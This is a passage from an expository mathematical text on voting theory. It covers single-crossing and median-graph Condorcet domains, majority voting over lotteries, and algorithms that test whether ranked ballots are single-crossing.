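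One voter from the town would prevent it. More generally, if every ranking in the domain has at least one voter, some voter always holds the majority's ranking. Gabrielle Demange extended the representative voter theorem to networks in this form in 2012.

Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015), in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences*, go beyond lines because a line suits preferences that depend on one characteristic, such as income, but in practice several may matter. They also prove that a star, a tree in which every outer place links directly to the centre, needs at least as many alternatives as it has places.

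Each outer ranking must reverse at least one pair of alternatives that are adjacent in the central ranking, or it would be the same ranking. Two outer rankings can't reverse the same pair, because the central ranking would then not be between them. The four alternatives in the example form three adjacent pairs, ab, bc and cd, and each of the three villages reverses a different one. With three alternatives there are only two adjacent pairs, too few for three outer rankings, so no tree can branch.

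Single-crossing preferences on a tree of voters guarantee both a Condorcet winner and a full majority ranking when the number of voters is odd. Single-peaked preferences on a tree of alternatives guarantee only the winner. Preferences are single-peaked on such a tree if each voter's top two, top three and so on always form a connected piece of it. Suppose x, y and z each link only to c, and three voters have the rankings cxyz, cyzx and czxy. These preferences are single-peaked on the tree and c is the Condorcet winner, but majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

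### Median rankings and median graphs

The town's ranking is the median of the villages' rankings. A median of three rankings is one that lies between each two of them. Three rankings have at most one median, because at least two of them agree on any given pair and the median must rank that pair the same way. When three voters hold one ranking each, the median is therefore the majority's ranking. Condorcet's rankings, xyz, yzx and zxy, have no median, because it would have to put x above y, y above z and z above x.

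Networks can have medians too. A network is a median graph if, for any three places, exactly one place lies on a shortest route between each pair of them. Trees and rectangular street grids are median graphs, but a ring of six places is not. The six strict rankings of x, y and z form such a ring when neighbours differ by swapping two adjacent alternatives. Condorcet's three rankings occupy every other place on this ring, and no place lies on a shortest route between each pair of them.

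Demange proved that majority rule has no cycles when voters' rankings can be placed on a median graph so that any ranking on a shortest route between two others is also between them as a ranking. Suppose three of the rankings order some x, y and z as Condorcet's voters do. Their places on the graph have a median, and the ranking there must be between each two of the three, which is impossible, as we have just seen. The domain therefore never contains Condorcet's three rankings, and a majority cycle can't occur without them. Clearwater and colleagues proved that there are still no cycles however many voters hold each ranking, even if nobody holds some of them.

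Their example of a network with loops is a cube. In it, a and b are one party's candidates, c and d are another's, and every voter ranks both of one party's candidates above both of the other's. A voter's ranking then depends on three separate choices: a or b, c or d, and which party comes first. Each combination is a corner of the cube, and changing one choice moves a voter along an edge.

| | a or b? | c or d? | Which party first? |
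|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (abdc) | a | d | a and b |
| Voter 2 (bacd) | b | c | a and b |
| Voter 3 (cdab) | a | c | c and d |
| Majority (abcd) | a | c | a and b |

The majority decides each question separately, and any combination of answers gives a valid ranking, so the majority preference cannot cycle. But again no voter holds the majority's ranking. The ranking of a and b switches on four parallel edges of the cube, so cutting one edge no longer separates the supporters of a from those of b.

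Puppe and Slinko proved that Demange's condition is necessary as well as sufficient for closed Condorcet domains, meaning domains that contain the majority's ranking whenever an odd number of voters all hold rankings from the domain. The graph links two rankings whenever no other ranking in the domain is between them. It is always a median graph, and a ranking is on a shortest path between two others exactly when it is between them.

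The easier part of the proof is showing that if three voters hold any three rankings from a closed Condorcet domain, the majority's ranking is their median and belongs to the domain. The harder part is showing that betweenness for rankings matches shortest routes on the graph. Adding the majority's rankings to any Condorcet domain makes it closed without creating cycles, so the theorem isn't limited to unusual domains. For example, the villages' three rankings form a Condorcet domain, and adding the town's ranking makes it closed.

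Majority cycles can occur even when the graph is a median graph. For example, the rankings xyz, zxy, zyx and yzx can be placed in that order around a ring of four, which is a median graph, but xyz, zxy and yzx produce Condorcet's cycle. Betweenness on this graph doesn't match betweenness among the rankings, because xyz lies on a shortest path between zxy and yzx but doesn't share their preference for z over x.

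Gao and Peng (2026), in *Coxeter Condorcet domains*, prove that two closed domains have the same graph exactly when the implications between preferences have the same pattern in both, after setting aside preferences that everyone shares and merging those that always occur together. In the tax example, the implications form a chain: ranking y above z implies ranking x above z, which implies ranking x above y. The opposite preferences form a second chain, in which ranking y above x implies ranking z above x, which implies ranking z above y. Every single-crossing sequence in which each step swaps one pair produces two such chains. In the village example, preferring a to b implies nothing about b and c, so the implications do not form chains like these.

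### Which domains always have a decisive voter

A closed Condorcet domain is single-crossing exactly when its graph is a line. Puppe and Slinko use this to prove a converse of the representative voter theorem. If every odd profile drawn from a domain has a decisive voter, the domain is either single-crossing or a closed Condorcet domain of exactly four rankings whose graph is a ring.

Suppose a domain always has a decisive voter. The majority's ranking is then always some voter's ranking, so the domain is a closed Condorcet domain and its graph is a median graph. Suppose also that some ranking has links to three others, as the town's does. No two of those three can be directly linked, because three rankings that all link to each other have no median. A shortest route between any two of them therefore passes through the central ranking, which makes it their median. If three voters hold the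 three outer rankings, the majority's ranking is the central one, which none of them holds. This contradicts the assumption that there is always a decisive voter, so no ranking has more than two links.

A connected network in which no place has more than two links is either a line or a ring. The places in a ring of three have no median. In a ring of five or more, one can choose three places whose shortest routes to each other together go all the way round and have no point in common, so those three have no median either. If every three places in such a network have a median, the network must therefore be a line or a ring of four.

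The rankings xyz, xzy, zyx and yzx form such a ring. These are the four rankings that couldn't be put in a single-crossing order when a voter with yzx joined the original three. Each voter with one of these rankings chooses separately whether to put x first or last and whether to put y above z. A majority decides each choice, and any two majorities have at least one voter in common. That voter agrees with the majority on both choices and is therefore decisive. This argument doesn't extend to the candidates' cube, which involves three choices, because three majorities need not have a voter in common.

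The converse applies to sets of rankings, each of which any number of voters may hold. A particular profile can have a decisive voter without being single-crossing. If two people from the town join the village committee, for instance, the majority's ranking is the same as the newcomers', but the villagers still can't be arranged in a line. A designer who doesn't know how many people hold each ranking has to exclude branching points to guarantee a decisive voter.

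### When a single-crossing domain can grow

A Condorcet domain is maximal if adding any other ranking would make a majority cycle possible. Puppe and Slinko show that a domain whose graph is a branching tree is never maximal. In the village example, we can add the ranking badc, which combines the third village's swap of a and b with the second village's swap of c and d. For any three projects, badc orders them the same way as one of the existing rankings, so adding it can't create a cycle. The road map then has a loop through abcd, bacd, badc and abdc.

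The same thing can happen to a line. A maximal single-crossing domain, one that can't grow and stay single-crossing, runs from one ranking to its reverse by swapping one neighbouring pair at a time. Puppe and Slinko prove that it is also a maximal Condorcet domain exactly when every two successive swaps have an alternative in common. Their example is

abcd, acbd, acdb, adcb, dacb, dcab, dcba.

The pairs that swap are bc, bd, cd, ad, ac and ab, and each shares an alternative with the next. One can check directly that nothing can be added.

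| Alternatives | Orders that occur | What the domain excludes |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | abc, acb, cab, cba | b first |
| a, b, d | abd, adb, dab, dba | b first |
| a, c, d | acd, adc, dac, dca | c first |
| b, c, d | bcd, cbd, cdb, dcb | c last |

Each triple already has four orders, the most it can have without allowing a cycle. *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025) calls domains with this property copious. Any new ranking would therefore have to respect the same four exclusions. Neither b nor c can come first. If a comes first, c cannot come last, which leaves four rankings. If d comes first, c must be above b, which leaves three. All seven are already in the sequence.

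The sequence of seven budget rankings given earlier,

wxyz, xwyz, xywz, yxwz, yxzw, yzxw, zyxw,

doesn't meet the condition. The swap of x and y comes directly before the swap of w and z, and these pairs have no alternative in common. Making the swaps in the opposite order gives xyzw, which one can add without creating cycles. The result is the full set of eight single-peaked rankings on the line w, x, y, z.

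With the extra ranking, the domain admits xyzw, zyxw and yxwz, the rankings of the earlier committee in which no member's ranking matched the majority's. By the converse theorem, enlarging a maximal single-crossing domain on four or more alternatives always makes some committee of this kind possible.

For four alternatives there are 16 single-crossing sequences from abcd to dcba that swap one pair at a time, and only four of them meet the condition. Each swap is at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking. Successive swaps have an alternative in common only if exactly one of them is in the middle, so every other swap must be a middle one. The remaining three swaps must alternate between top and bottom, since otherwise some pair would swap back. These three can start at the top or the bottom, and the whole sequence can begin with a middle swap or with one at an end, which gives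 four sequences.

Puppe and Slinko prove that the condition is sufficient using a 2008 theorem by Galambos and Reiner. The maximal Condorcet domain containing a given maximal single-crossing sequence consists of all the rankings one can reach by repeatedly reversing the order of consecutive swaps that have no alternative in common. If the sequence has no such swaps, it is the whole domain.

In the sequence abcd, abdc, badc, bdac, dbac, dbca, dcba, c and d swap just before a and b do, and b and d swap just before a and c do. Reversing the order of the first two swaps adds the ranking bacd, and reversing the order of the other two adds bdca. The resulting nine rankings form the largest Condorcet domain possible with four alternatives.

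Gao and Peng extend the test for maximality beyond sequences to closed domains that are connected by single swaps and in which voters can disagree about every pair. Such a domain is maximal exactly when every direct implication between two preferences keeps either the preferred alternative or the less preferred one the same. In the tax example, "y above z" implies "x above z", which keeps z. "x above z" then implies "x above y", which keeps x.

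Single-crossing sequences also help describe larger domains. A peak-pit domain is a Condorcet domain in which every triple of alternatives includes one that is never ranked first of the three or never ranked last. *Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains* (2025) proved that a maximal Condorcet domain is connected exactly when it is peak-pit. Gao and Peng give a simpler proof, which shows that any gap between two neighbouring rankings in a peak-pit domain can be filled with a single-crossing sequence without creating cycles. A peak-pit domain with such a gap is therefore not maximal.

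### The cost of a decisive voter

Puppe and Slinko note that a maximal Condorcet domain can consist of only four rankings, forming a single ring, however many alternatives there are. One such ring is abcd, bdac, dcba and cadb. These rankings put each triple of alternatives in four different orders, and every other ranking of a, b, c and d puts some triple in one of the two remaining orders.

Condorcet domains can be much larger than any single-crossing domain. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest sizes for six and eight alternatives.

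| Alternatives | Single-crossing, at most | Single-peaked on a given line | Largest Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 16 | 32 | 45 |
| 8 | 29 | 128 | 224 |

*Coherent domains and improved lower bounds for the maximum size* (2025) shows that, for large enough n, some Condorcet domains on n alternatives contain more than 2.1973^n rankings, while the maximum size of a single-crossing domain grows only with the square of n. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2026) gives an even higher lower bound for large n, based on large domains found by searching on up to 20 alternatives.

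A domain's size is only a rough guide to how well it represents different opinions, because many of its rankings may be nearly the same. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore count the swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn a randomly chosen ranking into the nearest admissible one. They convert the average count into a score that is 1 if every ranking is admissible and 0 if only one is. In the tax example, four of the six rankings are admissible and the other two are one swap away. The average is a third of a swap, which is one-ninth of the maximum of three. The score is 1 minus twice this fraction, or about 0.78.

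With six alternatives there are 256,895 maximal Condorcet domains, counting domains that differ only in the names of the alternatives as one. Their average score is 0.495. The highest score is 0.649, for a domain of 32 rankings in which every voter puts one particular alternative either first or last, a second alternative either first or last among the rest, and so on. The largest domain, with 45 rankings, scores only 0.538.

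As the number of alternatives grows, the score of the top-scoring type approaches one-half, while the score of every single-crossing domain approaches zero. Two random rankings of many alternatives almost always disagree about close to half of the pairs. A single-crossing domain contains so few rankings that usually none of them agrees with a random ranking on much more than half of the pairs.

This is a serious restriction if voters could rank the alternatives in any order. It matters less if one characteristic, such as income, determines how people rank them, because nobody then holds the rankings that the domain excludes. The score is calculated as if all rankings were equally likely, so it is the same in both cases.

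## Voting on policies with uncertain results

In many votes, unlike those discussed so far, voters don't know exactly what each alternative would bring, because a candidate may change course after the election or a reform may turn out better or worse than planned. Such an alternative is a gamble, or lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Even if voters' preferences over sure outcomes are single-crossing, their preferences over gambles may not be.

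Suppose three voters stand at 0, 1 and 2 on a line of policies, and each voter's loss from a policy is the square root of its distance from their own position. Everyone prefers the nearer of two sure policies, so preferences over sure policies are single-crossing, and policy 1, the median voter's favourite, beats all the others in a majority vote. A coin flip between policies 0 and 2 gives each outer voter an even chance of losing nothing or losing 1.41, the square root of 2. The table gives the average losses.

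| Option | Voter at 0 | Voter at 1 | Voter at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 for sure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Policy 0.4 for sure | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.26 |

The coin flip beats policy 1 by two votes to one, with the median voter in the minority. But policy 0.4 beats the coin flip and policy 1 beats policy 0.4, each by two votes to one, so allowing one gamble has produced a majority cycle.

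Zeckhauser (1969) discovered the problem in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*. In one example, a club of 101 members must choose one entertainment for everybody. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. The football and ballet fans like the musical only slightly more than each other's favourite. The musical beats either football or ballet by 51 votes to 50, but a coin flip between those two beats the musical by 100 votes to 1. If the lover of musicals prefers football to ballet, football beats the coin flip by 51 votes to 50, completing a cycle.

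Zeckhauser also gave a test for three voters, one who likes the left alternative best, one the middle and one the right. The test sets each outer voter's utility at 100 for their favourite and 0 for their least favourite. If their utilities for the middle add up to more than 100, no gamble on the two extremes beats it. For example, a voter who gives the middle 70 will swap it only for a gamble with more than a 70 percent chance of their favourite. If the other gives it 60, they need more than a 60 percent chance of the opposite extreme, and no gamble can offer both because the chances can't total more than 100 percent. In the square-root example, each outer voter gives policy 1 a utility of only 29, so any gamble on the extremes that gives policy 0 a chance between 29 and 71 percent defeats it.

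### Squared distance

If each voter's loss is instead the square of the distance, the coin flip gives each outer voter an average loss of 2, compared with 1 for policy 1. All three voters therefore prefer policy 1.

Squared distance also makes preferences over all gambles single-crossing. For a voter at θ, the loss from policy x is

(x − θ)² = x² − 2θx + θ².

The average loss from a gamble therefore depends only on m, the average of x, and s, the average of x². If gamble A has averages m and s, and gamble B has m′ and s′, A's average loss exceeds B's by

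(s − s′) − 2θ(m − m′).

This is a straight line in θ, so it crosses zero at most once, and the voters who prefer A are all on one side of a single cut. In the vote between the coin flip and policy 0.4, for example, the cut is at 1.53, so only the voter at 2 prefers the coin flip. If two gambles have the same mean, everyone prefers the less spread-out one. The median voter is therefore decisive in every vote between two gambles, by the same argument as for sure alternatives.

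### Why risk aversion is not enough

Squared distance makes voters risk-averse, meaning that they prefer getting the average of a gamble's outcomes for certain to taking the gamble. Zeckhauser concluded that the problem would not arise if voters were mostly risk-averse. When policies lie on a line and voters are risk-averse, no gamble can beat the median voter's favourite in a majority vote. If a gamble's average outcome is m, a majority likes the median voter's favourite at least as much as m, and these voters like m at least as much as the gamble.

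But the median voter may still lose a vote between two gambles. Suppose gamble A is the coin flip between 0 and 2, and gamble B gives policy 1 with 90 percent probability and policies −1 and 3 with 5 percent probability each. The table compares the average losses when the loss is the distance, its square or its fourth power.

| Loss | Outer voters: A | Outer voters: B | Median voter: A | Median voter: B | Result |
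|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.2 | A wins 2–1 |
| Square | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 | B wins 3–0 |
| Fourth power | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1.6 | B wins 2–1 |

The median voter loses in the first and last rows, although voters with a fourth-power loss are very risk-averse. The median voter prefers A because B's small chance of a policy two units away outweighs its 90 percent chance of a perfect result. The outer voters care more about A's even chance of a policy two units from their own ideal points.

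*A social choice lemma on voting over lotteries* (Banks and Duggan, 2006) gives a similar example in which all three voters have the same strictly risk-averse loss function, shifted to each voter's own position. Banks and Duggan conclude that their result for squared distance does not extend much further.

### The Kartik–Lee–Rappoport representation

Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, worked out exactly which utility functions keep preferences single-crossing over all gambles. Let u(x, θ) be the utility of outcome x to a voter of type θ, where θ gives the voter's place in the order. The function must have the form

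u(x, θ) = g₁(x)f₁(θ) + g₂(x)f₂(θ) + h(θ).

The outcome terms, g₁ and g₂, can be any functions. The voter terms, f₁ and f₂, must each change sign at most once along the line of voters and must also be "ratio ordered". The last term, h, doesn't affect any comparison because it is the same for every outcome. Negative squared distance fits, since −(x − θ)² = (x)(2θ) + (−x²)(1) − θ².

If f₂ is always positive, ratio ordering means that f₁/f₂ never changes direction along the line of voters. In general, we can picture an arrow from the origin to the point (f₁(θ), f₂(θ)). Ratio ordering requires this arrow to turn in only one direction as θ rises, and by no more than half a turn. The difference in utility between two gambles is a₁f₁(θ) + a₂f₂(θ) for some numbers a₁ and a₂. It is positive when the arrow points to one side of a certain line through the origin and negative when it points to the other.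 The arrow changes sides at most once if it keeps turning one way within this limit, but if it turned back, it could change sides twice for some pair of gambles. A further condition covers borderline cases.

The form has only two products because the preferences of the voters at the two ends of the line tightly constrain the preferences of those in between. For any three reference outcomes, unless they are badly chosen, and any fourth outcome, w, there are three weights, adding up to 1, such that each end voter's utility from w is the weighted sum of their utilities from the reference outcomes. The weights are found by solving three equations in three unknowns.

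One gamble gives all four outcomes equal chances. A second moves a little probability from w to the reference outcomes in proportion to the three numbers, with a negative number reducing that outcome's probability. Both end voters are indifferent between the gambles. If a voter between them had a strict preference, the difference in utility between the gambles would go from zero to positive or negative and back to zero, which single-crossing forbids. Every voter is therefore indifferent, so the same three numbers give the utility of w for all of them. Subtracting the utility of one reference outcome from all the others leaves two products.

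For squared distance with reference outcomes 0, 1 and 2, the numbers for outcome 3 are 1, −3 and 3, because

(3 − θ)² = θ² − 3(1 − θ)² + 3(2 − θ)²

for every θ. With square roots, the numbers that are right for the voters at 0 and 2 are wrong for the voter at 1.

The result is simpler when the line has a first and a last voter. After rescaling, everyone's utility must be a weighted average of those two voters' utilities, with more weight on the last voter's utility for voters further along the line. If loss is squared distance, the outer voters' average loss from policy x is (x − 1)² + 1, which is the median voter's loss plus a constant, so the median voter must prefer one gamble to another whenever both outer voters do. If loss is the square root of distance, the outer voters' average loss is higher at policy 1 than at 0 or 2, even though policy 1 is the median voter's favourite.

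If the loss is a power of the distance, the square is the only power that keeps preferences over lotteries single-crossing when there are at least three types of voter and any point on the line can be an outcome. Other utilities also keep them single-crossing, including xθ + g(x), where θ is the voter's type and g is any function. Voters with such preferences may like some risks. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, policies lie between −1 and 1, the voters' types are −1, 0 and 1, and g(x) is 1/(|x| + 1), up to a constant. All three voters prefer a coin flip between 0 and 1 to policy 0.5 for sure. The median voter is still decisive, because the voters differ only in how much they want x to be large.

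The income tax example also has the required form, because a voter with income y consumes (1 − t)y + r(t), which is a sum of two products. If voters care only about their average consumption, the voter with the median income is decisive even when nobody knows which tax rate a candidate will choose. If they also dislike variation in consumption, their utility is a curved function of this sum and generally lacks that form.

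When the form fails, some group of three voters will reject the median voter's choice between two gambles, unless the failure involves only indifference. Kartik and colleagues apply this to an election in which two candidates who care only about winning can each offer either of those gambles. Both candidates offer the one the median voter likes less. If the form holds and the median voter likes the two candidates' best possible offers equally, each candidate makes that best offer.

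### Several issues and repeated votes

Banks and Duggan's result also covers policies with several dimensions, such as a tax rate and a defence budget. If a voter's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and their ideal policy, their average loss from a gamble is the squared distance from that ideal to the gamble's mean, plus the gamble's variance, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. The variance adds the same amount to every voter's loss, so a straight cut through the policy space separates the supporters of any two gambles, unless the gambles have equal means, in which case all voters agree.

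Suppose five voters stand at a centre and one unit to its north, south, east and west. Any line through the centre has at most two voters on either side. In a vote between two gambles, everyone who disagrees with the central voter is on the other side of a line that doesn't pass through the centre. At most two voters can therefore disagree, so the central voter is decisive. Banks and Duggan prove this for any odd number of voters when one of them is at such a centre, and for large populations spread continuously around such a point.

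In two or more dimensions, such a voter rarely exists. If the northern voter moves slightly east, the northern, southern and eastern voters all prefer some policies just east and slightly south of the centre to the centre itself. *Convex Choice* (2024) extends the search for suitable utility functions to voters who differ in several characteristics. Under regularity conditions, utility must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the voter's characteristics, with the constant and weights depending on the outcome. Squared distance has this form once we drop the part that depends only on the voter.

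Votes that affect later decisions are also choices between gambles. If legislators reject a bill, the next proposal may be better or worse, and voters who re-elect an incumbent don't know what policies will follow. Banks and Duggan show that, in a model of bargaining on a line with squared-distance losses in each period, a proposal passes exactly when the median voter approves it. In their model of repeated elections, an incumbent keeps office exactly when the median voter prefers the incumbent. Duggan (2014), in *Majority Voting Over Lotteries*, extends the conditions under which such a decisive voter exists, and points out that this simplifies these models because one person's decision can stand in for the whole vote.

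In such models, a series of policies over time can be treated as a gamble. If each year counts half as much as the year before, an endless series of policies is worth as much as a gamble that gives the first year's policy with probability 1/2, the second year's with probability 1/4, and so on. This helps only if all voters are equally patient.

Suppose project A brings everyone benefits of 1, 0 and 6 in three successive years, and project B brings 0, 5 and 0. Three voters multiply next year's benefits by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and benefits two years away by the square of that number. Project A is then worth 1.54, 1.96 and 3.16 to them, and project B is worth 1.5, 2 and 3. The least and most patient voters prefer A, so it defeats B, the median voter's choice, even though nothing is uncertain. Kartik and colleagues use these two streams of benefits to show that ordinary discounting is incompatible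 with single-crossing when there are three or more periods.

### Adding up single-crossing gains

A policy can be a gamble because the state of the world is uncertain. Suppose three voters agree that the economy is equally likely to grow or shrink, and a reform would bring them the following gains.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the economy grows | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Gain if it shrinks | −3 | −3 | −3 |
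| Average gain | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the voters knew the state of the economy, they would all agree, so their preferences would be single-crossing in either state. Under uncertainty, only voter 2 wants the reform, so it loses.

Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, found the condition that prevents this. They consider gains that can go from negative to positive along the line of voters but never back. Their condition, signed-ratio monotonicity, is that wherever a voter gains in one state and loses in another, the ratio of loss to gain must not rise from that voter to those further right. In the example, the ratios are 1.5, 0.75 and 1.5, so the condition fails between voters 2 and 3.

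A voter wants the reform only if the odds of growth against shrinkage are higher than the voter's ratio. Growth must be more than 1.5 times as likely as shrinkage for voter 1, but only more than 0.75 times as likely for voter 2. If the ratio never rises from left to right, everyone to the right of a supporter also supports the reform, whatever the odds. For instance, if voter 3 gained 5 from the reform in a growing economy, the ratios would be 1.5, 0.75 and 0.6. The average gains would then be −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the reform would pass.

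Quah and Strulovici prove that, with two states, the average stays single-crossing for every possible set of odds if and only if the condition holds. With more states, every pair must meet the condition. Gains that always rise along the line, as they do under increasing differences, meet the condition automatically.

This condition is less demanding than Kartik and colleagues' because it concerns only sums with positive weights. Comparing two arbitrary gambles requires adding the utilities of one gamble's outcomes and subtracting the utilities of the other's, so the weights can have either sign.

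One person is more risk-averse than another if the first prefers a sure outcome to a gamble whenever the second does. The sure outcome's advantage over the gamble is the average of its advantages over the gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the comparison needs only positive weights. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, use this to prove that risk aversion rises along a line of people exactly when the advantage of any outcome over any other is single-crossing and, for each sure outcome, its advantages over the others satisfy Quah and Strulovici's condition, signed-ratio monotonicity.

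The first condition applies to each pair in both directions, so everyone must rank the sure outcomes alike. The result therefore suits a committee whose members all want higher profits but differ in their willingness to take risks. In a vote between a sure profit and a gamble, the member with the median attitude to risk is decisive.

That member may not be decisive between two gambles. Suppose the possible profits are 0, 1, 2 and 3 million. Gamble A gives 2 million with 90 percent probability and nothing otherwise. Gamble B gives 1 million with 60 percent probability and 3 million otherwise.

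| Member | Utility of 0, 1, 2 and 3 million | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least risk-averse | 0, 30, 60, 100 | 54 | 58 |
| Middle | 0, 50, 80, 100 | 72 | 70 |
| Most risk-averse | 0, 80, 95, 100 | 85.5 | 88 |

Gamble B wins by two votes to one. The least risk-averse member likes its chance of 3 million, and the most risk-averse member likes its guarantee of at least 1 million.

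### Candidates whose later policy is unknown

The most important votes on gambles are probably elections, since voters can't be sure what a candidate will do in office. Kenneth Shepsle modelled ambiguous candidates as gambles over policies in 1972. He extended Black's median result to some of these contests and showed that it fails in others. A board of directors faces a similar choice when it picks a chief executive, since each candidate offers a range of possible earnings. In Zeckhauser's example, two parties agree to toss a coin between their candidates for mayor, Smith and Jones, to keep out Brown, who would otherwise win.

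The evidence doesn't support the squared distance that models of such votes often assume. Tiemann (2019), in *The shape of utility functions and voter attitudes towards risk*, used 90 post-election surveys from 44 countries and territories to estimate the power of left–right distance that best explained people's votes. Most estimates were near 1, which implies indifference to risk, and none was close to 2. Voters seemed slightly risk-averse in Japan, South Africa and Ukraine, and risk-seeking in Bulgaria, Portugal and Taiwan. These are averages for whole electorates, and each estimate depends partly on how much weight the model gives to left–right distance. Berinsky and Lewis (2007), in *An Estimate of Risk Aversion in the U.S. Electorate*, likewise found that American voters don't show the strong risk aversion that squared distance implies.

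Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When Do Voters Stop Caring?*, studied millions of anonymous ballots from the 2020 US election, using votes on state ballot measures to estimate how far people were from each party. In Californian contests between two Democrats, more conservative voters were more likely to leave the contest blank, and in contests between two Republicans, more liberal voters were. A loss based on squared distance predicts the opposite, because the difference between two candidates who are close to each other would then matter most to the voters furthest from them. The ballots fit better with a loss that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. Blank votes are an imperfect measure of indifference, because people may also skip a contest when they know little about the other party's candidates.

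A loss that levels off as distance grows can bring back the cycle in the opening example. If the loss at distance d is 1 − e^(−d²), the outer voters have an average loss of 0.49 from the coin flip between 0 and 2, against 0.63 from policy 1. An unpredictable candidate could then defeat one who is certain to carry out the median voter's favourite policy. If the loss equals the distance, no gamble can beat that favourite. But the median voter may still be outvoted when every candidate is unpredictable, as in the choice between gambles A and B on the line of policies.

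The median voter is more reliably decisive when one candidate is clearly to the right of the other. Suppose one candidate will choose policy 0 or 1 with equal chances, and the other will choose 1 or 2. We can match 0 with 1 and 1 with 2, so that the second candidate's policy is further right in each match. If a voter's loss is the distance from her ideal policy, or any higher power of that distance, voters further right gain at least as much from each move to the right. The same is true of the average gain, so preferences between the two candidates are single-crossing. Kartik and colleagues note that this property, called increasing differences, is enough for gambles ordered in this way. Cases in which one candidate could turn out to be on either side of the other are harder.

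These results assume that voters agree on the probabilities. Suppose again that the loss is squared distance, and that a newcomer runs against a candidate who is certain to choose policy 1. If the voter at 0 expects the newcomer to choose policy 0 and the voter at 2 expects policy 2, both vote for the newcomer, who wins by two votes to one. The utility function still has the form that the theorem requires, but the voters are comparing different gambles.

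## Testing whether real ballots are single-crossing

In most examples so far, we could order the voters by something we knew about them, such as their incomes. Ranked ballots usually come without that information, and trying every order would take too long, since 30 ballots can be arranged in more than 10^32 ways. A computer can find the order much faster by comparing ballots.

### Finding an order

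Elkind and colleagues give a method that counts disagreements between ballots. The distance between two ballots is the number of pairs of alternatives that they rank in opposite orders. In a single-crossing order each pair switches at most once, so if Bob stands between Ann and Carl, the distance from Ann to Carl is the distance from Ann to Bob plus the distance from Bob to Carl.

Suppose five ballots arrive in the order acdb, dacb, abcd, dcba, adcb. The method uses two different ballots as reference points, here the first two. They rank a and d in opposite orders, and also c and d, so the distance between them is 2. Ballot 1 gets position 0 and ballot 2 gets position 2. Each remaining ballot's distances to these two determine its position.

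| Ballot | Distance from ballot 1 | Distance from ballot 2 | Where it belongs | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (abcd) | 2 | 4 | left of ballot 1, since 4 = 2 + 2 | −2 |
| 4 (dcba) | 4 | 2 | right of ballot 2, since 4 = 2 + 2 | 4 |
| 5 (adcb) | 1 | 1 | between them, since 2 = 1 + 1 | 1 |

If the distances for some ballot didn't add up in any of these three ways, the profile couldn't be single-crossing. Here they add up for every ballot, and sorting the ballots by position gives abcd, acdb, adcb, dacb, dcba.

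The last step checks this order. The distances between neighbouring ballots are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the running totals are 2, 3, 4 and 6. These equal the direct distances from the first ballot to each of the others. If any pair had switched and then switched back, the running total would be larger than the direct distance. The profile is therefore single-crossing, and the majority's ranking is that of the middle ballot, adcb.

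The check is necessary because a ballot can fit the two landmarks without fitting the other ballots. Take the ballots xyz, xzy, zyx and yzx, with the first two as landmarks. The method puts zyx at position 3 and yzx at −2, which gives the order yzx, xyz, xzy, zyx. The disagreements between neighbouring ballots add up to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, but the two end ballots, yzx and zyx, disagree about only one pair, so the order is not single-crossing. No other order can work, because the method always finds a valid order if there is one.

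This takes time roughly proportional to the number of voters times the number of alternatives times the logarithm of the number of alternatives. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) reduces the logarithm to its square root.

Ballots with ties are harder to test. If a tie means that the voter is truly indifferent, one can still quickly check whether the voters can be ordered so that, for each pair of alternatives, the indifferent voters stand between the two groups of supporters. But a tie may only mean that the ballot doesn't show which alternative the voter prefers. The test is then whether some way of breaking the ties would make the profile single-crossing. Elkind and colleagues report that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

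### Forbidden patterns

You can prove that a profile is single-crossing by giving a suitable order of the voters. If no such order exists, you can prove that from just three or four of the ballots, which will contain one of two patterns that rule out every order. *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger, 2015) describes both patterns.

We have already seen one of them, in which each of three voters disagrees with the other two about some pair of alternatives. Condorcet's profile and the budget committee are both examples.

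The other pattern involves four voters and two pairs of alternatives.

| | a or b? | c or d? |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | c |
| Voter 2 | a | d |
| Voter 3 | b | c |
| Voter 4 | b | d |

Whichever voter comes first in the line, two different voters would both have to come second. The ballots xyz, xzy, zyx and yzx, which we couldn't put in order earlier, form this pattern, with x and y as one pair and y and z as the other.

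The same three authors proved in 2013 that every profile containing neither pattern is single-crossing. So if a profile of any size is not single-crossing, three or four of its voters are enough to show it. The pairs in a pattern may share alternatives, and Elkind and colleagues count 30 essentially different forbidden profiles when the rankings are written out in full.

A computer can find a forbidden pattern about as fast as it can test whether a profile is single-crossing. No pattern involves more than six alternatives, so if we divide the alternatives into seven groups, we can delete at least one group without destroying the pattern. Repeating this soon leaves a profile small enough to search directly.

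### Why random ballots rarely pass

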